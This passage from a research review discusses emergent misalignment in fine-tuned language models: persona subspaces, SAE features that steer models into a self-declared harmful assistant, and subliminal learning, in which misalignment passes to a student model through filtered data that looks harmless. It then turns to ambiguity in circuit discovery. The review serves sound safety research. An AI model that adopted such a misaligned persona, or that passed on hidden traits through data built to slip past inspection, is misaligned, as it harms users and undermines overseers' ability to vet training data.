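Editing the weights after training failed as well. Nadaf removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added a persona vector at increasing strengths. The edited model's preference for misaligned answers began to rise at the same strength as the unedited model's. When he extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had removed, so the model could still form the same activations by other means.

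### What the intervention removed along with the misalignment

The successful intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour. A score for how consistently the model had learned it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of this drop follows from the measurement, since both scores use the same alignment ratings and a model that gives only good answers gives no bad advice. But the intervention may also have removed the model's ability to portray a bad adviser, or any character at all, which Nadaf did not test.

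The result comes from a single model. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt, who found that a similar removal reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes. They also found that steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction is evidently a different intervention from preventing the model from using it.

It is also unclear whether the subspace came from pretraining or was shaped by instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through both, and it overlaps substantially with a direction associated with the assistant's usual character. The overlap doesn't explain the effect, because removing only the part of the subspace perpendicular to that direction still gave 0.0% misalignment.

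His model also failed to reproduce the control that gives the inference account much of its appeal. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. To find an effect of intent, Nadaf had to use a finer measure, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(a_i^{\text{bad}} \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^{\text{good}} \mid q_i)\right].$$

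He calculated how much the first update of fine-tuning would raise $M$. Insecure code raised it more than the educational version did on 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. Ordinary, harmless chat data raised $M$ slightly more efficiently than insecure code. Most of the early rise in $M$ is therefore unrelated to bad intent, as the accumulation account would predict.

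The accounts also differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more domains. If the model is inferring an author, bad answers in four domains are stronger evidence that the author is reckless than the same number in one. If updates spill over, having less data per domain might dilute the effect. Nadaf found that training on four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers more than merging four separately trained models did. When he also counted the aligned answers, as $M$ does, the comparison reversed. The judge rated 26.9% of the four-domain model's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for single domains, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). These results only weakly support the inference account's prediction.

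### One feature at a time

A subspace can contain several traits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested individual SAE features in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and fine-tuned a second copy on good answers in the same domain. For each SAE feature $i$ they then computed

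$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\text{good}},$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average activation on 44 test prompts. Subtracting the copy trained on good answers removes changes that any training on medicine, say, would cause.

Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with harm and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active, while features for refusal and empathy became less active. The team picked 25 to 39 promising features per model by reading their descriptions, then used them one at a time to steer the models fine-tuned on good answers.

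| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering one feature | Features that induced misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% | 5 of 25 |

The 62% came from a feature that is normally active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made the model adopt the voice of a self-declared harmful assistant, though in some answers the model added that its suggestions were hypothetical. The table shows each feature's result at the steering strength that gave the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

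The baseline was steering with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of strongly changed features. The average best rate for random features was 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked features. So steering alone does not explain the effect in those models. The reported figures do not include Gemma 3 27B, which had the 62% result.

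Steering can show that a feature is able to produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning produced misalignment through that feature. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature changed during fine-tuning and how well steering with it worked. They also tried steering misaligned models against features. Doing this with one Gemma 2 feature, which is active on megalomaniacal declarations, cut misalignment to about 1%, but doing it with the features that had induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across the three domains. If steering with a feature causes misalignment in an aligned model, but steering against it doesn't stop misalignment in a misaligned one, the misaligned model is probably using something else.

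### Testing the documents that activate a feature

If these features come from pretraining, the models should have learned them from certain kinds of text. The training data of the four models is not public, so Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, and first-person accounts of abuse. Sarcasm features activated on text with a mocking tone about many subjects.

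A high activation shows that a feature responds to a document, but not that the document helped create the feature. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples, address that question more directly. The team instead tested whether the documents could induce misalignment. For three features, they selected the 1,000 best-scoring documents, generated a user prompt to match each one, and had a language model clean up the text while preserving its content and tone. They then fine-tuned models on these pairs.

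The human-written text did not reliably induce misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. A language model then used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Fine-tuning on these synthetic pairs gave up to 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3 27B, with just under 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs inspired by random documents gave 4.0% at the same learning rate. The subject of the documents therefore matters, but it has little effect unless it is presented in an assistant's answers.

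The result fits the idea that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the assistant's role. But it could also be that a chat model trained to reply with fan pages mostly loses its ability to hold a conversation. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effects of other peculiarities of text written by a language model.

Vetter and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, researchers had produced emergent misalignment only with synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow and found broad misalignment with both the most upvoted answers and, to a greater degree, the downvoted ones. Because these texts were already in question-and-answer form, the result suggests that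 format may matter more than whether a human wrote the text. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable because Zhang and colleagues averaged ratings of alignment and harmlessness instead of counting only coherent misaligned answers.

Training on the best chemistry answers also did some damage, which is odd because those answers hardly suggest a malicious character. A plausible explanation is that almost any further training weakens a model's earlier safety training, and that bad answers add to the effect.

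### Changing what the model saw in pretraining

None of these experiments altered the pretraining data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) altered it in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each prompt names a task and then gives a sequence of steps drawn from one domain. The task determines which steps belong in the answer, and every task has two acceptable versions. The team called one version aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is worse. In one task, for example, the aligned version gives the last step of the sequence and the misaligned version gives the first.

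The researchers pretrained the model on a mixture of the aligned and misaligned versions, then fine-tuned it to give the aligned version everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it to give the misaligned version for a single task in a single domain, and measured how much more often it gave that version in other domains.

On the hardest task, the increase was about 7 percentage points when misaligned examples had made up 32.5% of the pretraining data and about 15 when they had made up all of it. The behaviour also became stronger in the domain used for fine-tuning, but that does not explain the whole difference, because the increase in other domains rose from 20% to 37% of the increase in that domain. On the easiest task, the increase stayed between 15 and 18 points regardless of the pretraining mixture.

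So prior exposure can make a behaviour spread further, at least for a task the model has not learned well. But a model pretrained on data in which nearly a third of the examples were misaligned had still seen many of them, so the comparison does not show what would happen without any exposure. Because the two versions are arbitrary, the result also shows that a habit can spread across domains even when it has nothing to do with good or bad character.

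Askin and colleagues also fine-tuned larger, existing models on harmful English text. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. For instance, training on bad medical advice harmed the models' financial advice more than their summaries of medical texts. A purely general evil persona would not produce this pattern, because it should affect summaries as much as advice.

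### Does similarity explain the spread better than character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation from training examples to similar prompts. They worked with 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and calculated each test prompt's distance from the average training prompt:

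$$\text{distance}(x) = 1 - \cos\left(h(x), \bar h_{\text{train}}\right).$$

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The accumulation account predicts this, because a larger overlap $a^\top b$ means a larger side effect.

The correlation is weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the groups' average scores, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the result from the best layer, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. In Li and colleagues' three advice datasets, but not in their insecure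 code dataset, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may give a model more room to say something harmful.

In one study, the strongest evidence that a model does more than infer a bad author from bad content came from changing the format of the training data. Researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code that returns the same advice, and insecure code as answers to someone asking for help. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model were only inferring a bad author, the format should have mattered less.

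Format also affected the direction associated with misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised its misalignment to 15.3%.

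Nadaf had reported a similarity of 0.90 between models trained separately on three datasets of advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for datasets of the same format, but it does not establish a common direction for all emergent misalignment. Nadaf also found that code shared the persona subspace, but he extracted that subspace from descriptions of speakers, not from a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

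Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness tended to fall with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models. The average for the instructed models was −0.08, and Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the correlations for the instructed models ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. In Olmo, the instructed and fine-tuned models followed almost the same pattern, so the argument holds for only some of the models.

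However, distance did not predict the large changes in the harmfulness of answers when the team added a few random tokens to the end of a question. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. If some directions matter more than others, overall similarity is too crude a measure, and a persona feature could be one of the directions that matter.

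A mixture of the two accounts seems most likely. Persona features can spread misalignment from one subject to another, and how misaligned the model's response is depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data in task and format.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The training text in the experiments so far is recognisably bad, but in subliminal learning it has no visible connection with the behaviour it produces. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

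One explanation is token entanglement, which is interference between the unembedding vectors of unrelated tokens. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "087" have length one and a dot product of 0.1. If an instruction to love owls adds $2u_{\text{owl}}$ to the final activation, the score of "087" rises by 0.2, which makes it about 1.2 times as likely relative to a token whose score is unchanged. A student model trained on lists with slightly too many 087s would shift its activations towards $u_{087}$, which would also raise the score of "owl". This can happen even if owls and 087 are not associated in the pretraining text.

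*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested part of this idea by telling models to love particular numbers and recording how the scores of 18 animals changed. The similarity between the output vectors for an animal and a number correlated with the change in score at 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 in the 70B version. Two Qwen models, which split numbers into single digits, showed no positive association once the whole number was scored. The study did not train any student models, so its results limit what the similarity of output vectors can explain but don't identify how a preference passes from teacher to student.

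The cause may be accidental connections outside the network's output layer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which preferences passed to the student without entanglement at the output layer. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. Noise should have weakened the shift if meaningful associations between animals and numbers carried the preference.

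The effect is also fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA ,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

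The preference also depended on the text around the question. In one test, a Qwen model was trained with its usual opening instruction, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. It named the wolf in 50% of answers when given that instruction again and in 13% without it. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles. A researcher could reasonably attribute the preference to the early MLPs at that word, but the attribution would hold only for that instruction and that way of training.

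Results also differ between laboratories. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe saw some preferences rise to almost 100% in the 8B version. Misalignment can pass between models in a similar way. Askin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a misaligned teacher's answers to harmless prompts, after filtering out anything that looked misaligned, and the student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6%. The rate rose only to 25.6% when the training data were answers to mathematics problems. In such cases, someone reading the fine-tuning data would have little warning of what the model would learn from it.

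### Which stage of training is responsible?

Nadaf found directions that could produce misalignment in models without harmful fine-tuning, as did Vetter and colleagues. This is good evidence that an earlier stage of training made the misalignment possible, but both studies used instruction-tuned models, so that stage could be pretraining or instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison between models that had only been pretrained and models fine-tuned on harmful data. On their two larger sets of questions, the harmlessness scores of the two kinds of model had an average correlation of about 0.30. If that correlation reflects direct inheritance from pretraining, the inheritance accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores between questions.

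Some of the differences clearly come from fine-tuning. The same model becomes half as misaligned when it is fine-tuned on medical advice rewritten as code. Pretraining can't explain this difference because it was identical in both cases. The same is true of the effects of adapter rank and of the opening instruction on subliminal learning.

The spread depends on both pretraining and fine-tuning. Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, 27.7% of its answers were misaligned, but none were when he fine-tuned it without access to the persona subspace. Removing either the harmful data or the subspace removes the whole effect, so both can be causes of the misalignment, and it makes no sense to assign a percentage to each.

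Finding out what pretraining contributes would require changing it. Nadaf suggests, but did not try, training on text in which an author's traits are less correlated across subjects, so that bad medical advice is no longer a sign of bad financial advice. If a model infers the character of a text's author, the effects of the same harmful fine-tuning should then spread much less to other subjects. If the spread comes mainly from similar prompts and formats, it should hardly change.

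## Does a behaviour have one circuit?

Removing Nadaf's persona subspace after fine-tuning cut misalignment by only about a third, perhaps because the model could produce the behaviour in other ways. A behaviour may likewise have more than one circuit. A circuit discovery program normally returns one circuit per run, and researchers often describe that circuit as the way the model performs the task. This description is too strong if several different circuits would pass the same tests.

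### Finding a circuit

The standard example is indirect-object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers often study this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. An edge connects two of these components if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of the model's edges. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with separate edges into each head's query, key and value.

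Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit for IOI. She writes a few hundred prompts of this form with different names. She pairs each prompt with a contrast prompt that differs only in what the circuit should respond to. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves almost everything else the same. Her metric $M$ is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which might be +4 on the original prompt and −4 on the contrast.

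She also has to choose whether a removed edge carries zero, an average or the activation from the contrast prompt.

Next she scores the edges. ACDC, a widely used program, works backwards from the output and replaces one edge at a time. It measures the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Edge $e$ leaves the current circuit $C$ for good if its removal adds less than a threshold $\tau$:

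$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus e}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_C) < \tau .$$

Testing every edge this way is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric,

$$\text{effect}(e) \approx (a_{\text{contrast}} - a_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the activation that the edge carries. The researcher then keeps the highest-ranked edges, say the top 5%.

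Finally, she tests the circuit on new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score faithfulness with a ratio like the one for activation patching,

$$f = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. In the example, a circuit that brings the metric to +2.4 scores $(2.4+4)/(4+4) = 0.8$. She should also remove only the circuit and check that the rest of the model can no longer do the task.

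### Each step can change the result

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed which edges EAP selected. The circuit that ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests the heads in a layer, although the heads are numbered arbitrarily. When Chen and colleagues varied this order, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them and 608 in at least one.

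The choice of replacement activations also has a large effect. With zeros in place of contrast activations, the ACDC circuits grew to about 2,200 edges on average. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a case in which two replacements lead to opposite conclusions. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model choosing between two capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so setting them to zero removed a constant that the model depended on, and there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular capital.

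What a circuit has to reproduce depends on the metric. Chen and colleagues used a method that learns which edges to keep, and compared a loss based on the full output distribution with one based only on the right answer. Across repeated runs, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap (as before, shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.34 with the full-distribution loss and 0.064 with the right-answer loss. Matching the whole distribution restricts the choice of edges more, but some of the edges it selects may have nothing to do with choosing a name.

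In the final test of a circuit, some researchers keep only the selected edges, while others keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions of the test to the same set of edges in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Accuracy was 85 percentage points higher with the second version. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete because the test restored connections that the discovery program had removed.

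### When either of two components is enough

Better settings cannot remove all of this variation. Suppose heads A and B both copy "Mary" to the output, and either head alone is enough to produce the right answer.

| Heads left intact | Right answer? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| Only A | Yes |
| Only B | Yes |
| Neither | No |

Removing either head A or head B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time would conclude that both are irrelevant. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Both resulting circuits are faithful, as is the circuit that contains both heads. The circuit is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and more prompts of the same kind will not distinguish them.

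Removing the circuit helps in this example. If the researcher proposes A alone and removes it, the model still answers correctly, so she knows that she has missed something. Only a circuit with both heads passes both tests. But if she then asks for the smallest faithful circuit, as many discovery methods do, she is back to choosing between A and B. (A fact stored separately in English and Arabic is a different case, because each copy serves different prompts.)

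Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 how common such ambiguity can be. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the study, the team trained networks on Boolean functions, which map a few true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that the team could test every candidate explanation. Some networks contained several circuits that reproduced the function without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not resolve the ambiguity, because several algorithms matched. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

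Compensation is a related problem, in which a second component becomes active only after the first is removed. Chen and colleagues recount two early examples. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name in GPT-2's IOI circuit, backup heads that had been mostly inactive took over. McGrath and colleagues found that other components made up for an ablated head or layer, and called this the hydra effect.

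Suppose the main heads contribute 3 points to a metric of 4, a backup head contributes 0.5 and everything else contributes 0.5. When a researcher ablates the main heads, the backup head's contribution rises to 2.5, so the metric falls only to 3. This 1-point drop is a third of what the main heads contributed in the intact model. To detect the backup head's compensation, the researcher has to measure the other components' contributions before and after the ablation, as well as the output.

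### Two accurate circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then searched for a second with a penalty on every edge the first had used. Both circuits chose the right name on 100% of prompts. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

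The evidence does not quite support the team's conclusion that several mechanisms are active side by side in normal use. When they removed the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's edges were still in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. So the second circuit did not keep performing the task by itself. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the model's other remaining edges may disrupt the second circuit. With so many possible subsets of 32,491 edges, an optimiser may also be able to assemble one that solves the task in a way the intact model does not.

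Circuits from repeated searches also shared some structure. Twenty circuits shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them, but those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and three of them alone gave 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from existing circuits, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they searched again with the three edges excluded, they found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. They found accurate circuits without these edges only after splitting the prompts by the order in which the names first appear ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). Whether the three edges are necessary therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

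Removing any one of the same three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, a drop that single ablations would have missed. This can't be the simple case of heads A and B, because the three edges form a single path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Cutting a path twice should do no more damage than cutting it once, so these edges must also serve other paths. Accuracy of 31% is also well below chance, so the damaged model usually scores the wrong name higher, which suggests that something in it now pushes the output towards that name.

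### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits performed the same computation. Three studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree.

| Study | Models and tasks | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Five Pythia models; copying a sequence, subject–verb agreement | How common the words are | Circuits work almost as well on words of other frequencies |
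| Rai and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B; IOI and three other tasks | Wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts | In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit is faithful on the other variant |
| Mahale | GPT-2 small; IOI | The settings of the discovery method | 73% of pairs of settings lead to different descriptions of the circuit |

Bayat Makou and colleagues gave models a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and then the start of the sequence again, and had them supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands of the pretraining corpus, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each condition and model. In Pythia-1.4B, the average edge overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. The circuits were right on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from the others, so the differences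 in their edges don't by themselves show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The opening token determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 57.7% when they tested a circuit on the other rule. The lack of a similar drop between word frequencies is therefore evidence against separate mechanisms for them.

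Still, the circuits are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes this to size, because the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. For subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

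Rai and colleagues changed more than the vocabulary. For example, they wrote versions of IOI with two or three people, and for entity binding (remembering which object is in which box) they asked about objects at different positions in a list. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit for each one and tested it on the other. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In total, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) succeeded.

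Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall greater than the sampling noise as a failure, however small. They also compared circuits at a fixed share of the model's edges, so some one-way transfers may only mean that one variant needs more of the same components than the other.

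These results conflict less than they appear to. Rai and colleagues also tested sequence completion, which is nearly the same task as the copying in the Pythia study. On that task, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Most of the failures came from IOI and entity binding, and entity binding accounted for 101 of the 136 pairs. A circuit may well transfer between common and rare words on a simple copying task but fail when the structure of the prompt changes.

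A faithful circuit can also combine mechanisms for different tasks. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts, they found a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found separately for each task scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who believed she was studying one task could not have told from the faithfulness score that she had combined two mechanisms.

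### The effect of reasonable settings

Mahale's result is harder to reconcile with the Pythia study. He combined settings from published software in 15,840 ways, of which 7,561 produced a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. He then used a fixed rule to describe each circuit by its size and dominant layers. The most common description, at 41%, was many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28%, was a few components in late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced the rate of disagreement between descriptions from 73% to 59%, more than fixing any other setting did.

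Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest ones had an accuracy of about 51%, so they barely did the task. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges always got the same description, but so did random circuits of that size. It is fairer to leave size out of the description and compare only circuits of equal size. Even then, 27% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

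Mahale also argues that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. His evidence is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two circuits are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} .$$

Kappa was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size, so the circuits' errors were almost unrelated. This is weak evidence that the accurate circuits use different mechanisms, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts must agree on at least 90% of them. A kappa near zero means only that their few errors fall on different prompts.

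The same calculation weakens an argument on the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that circuits in the four larger Pythia models agreed on 78–93% of individual prompts, and take this as a sign that the circuits function alike. But the circuits' average accuracy in each of these models was between 88% and 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Both studies may therefore have found circuits that mostly succeed and occasionally fail on different prompts, and described them in opposite ways.

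The better evidence from the Pythia models comes from a test that doesn't depend on circuits. The team replaced the activation at the last position with one from a prompt whose words had a different frequency. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same frequency band. These models therefore seem to process rare and common words in much the same way at that point. Mahale ran no comparable test, so his results are better evidence about the discovery methods than about how many mechanisms GPT-2 has for IOI.

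### Testing every subset

Discovery methods search only a small part of the possible circuits, although a researcher who limits herself to a dozen or so components can test every combination of them.

Yavuz did this for neurons that affect two-step questions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three smaller models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. He then set 12 selected neurons to the activations they have when the model is asked only the first step, such as who the main character is. For most of the questions, the answer changed to the intermediate one, such as "Simba". Random neurons never had this effect.

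He measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each chain. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of the 10 Qwen chains where the full group worked, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

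These alternatives need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose six neurons each lower the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 point. If the model starts 2.5 points in favour of "Scar", any three neurons are enough, and there are ten ways to split the six into two groups that both work. If it starts at 3.5 points, any four are enough, and every two groups of four overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence has changed. The data look much like this. The effects roughly added up, and disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 chains where the model was less confident but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

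In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on attention heads. They used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that other researchers had trained with one recipe but different random seeds. All six chose the right name in at least 98.9% of IOI prompts. For each of the 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads, the team replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

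Switching the answer more than 90% of the time took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. When the team extended the search to all 144 heads, exactly one pair was sufficient in each of those five models. This is the best evidence here that a circuit claim can have a unique answer, but it covers only which heads carry the answer at the last token, not how the model computed it.

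The answer also depends on the threshold. At 95%, some of the models that differed only in their seed needed two heads and others needed three. If the best pair in a model switches the answer 94% of the time and the best trio 97%, its circuit has two heads at a 94% threshold and three at 95%. Estimating the success rates from too few prompts adds errors. With 100 prompts, the usual procedure accepted a claim 38% of the time when the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold.

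Differences between seeds are not evidence of non-identifiability within a model. Five models trained from different seeds could each have exactly one circuit for the same behaviour, and all five circuits could be different. Each model would then have an unambiguous explanation, but that explanation would not apply to the others.

### How much is due to broad training?

None of these studies varied how broad the pretraining data was, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of breadth. The small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied learned only Boolean functions and still had many valid explanations, so this can happen without broad training.

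Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect multiple circuits for the same behaviour in any large network. If the effects of edges on the output roughly add up, two circuits give the same answer whenever their sums are close enough. Thirty edges have more than a billion subsets, so many of those subsets must have nearly equal sums, and the model's margin of confidence keeps the small differences between them from changing the answer. The argument depends on the number of edges and on their effects adding up locally, not on the training data.

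Results from the Pythia models support the same conclusion. The models were all trained on the same corpus, so differences in the breadth of the data cannot explain why the overlap between circuits from different frequency bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Size may have an indirect effect, because a larger model can learn more from the same text, and the smallest model was also poor at the task.

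Broad pretraining more plausibly explains why different prompts for one task use different components. A model trained on news reports, chat logs and film scripts may have learned several partial rules for predicting the next name, each of which applies to only some prompts. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a single algorithm. A network trained on one sentence template would be less likely to learn several rules. If this is right, broad pretraining mainly limits how far a circuit generalises, while the ambiguity on a fixed set of prompts comes more from the size of the network and the way researchers search it.

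## Do sparse autoencoders separate what pretraining has mixed?

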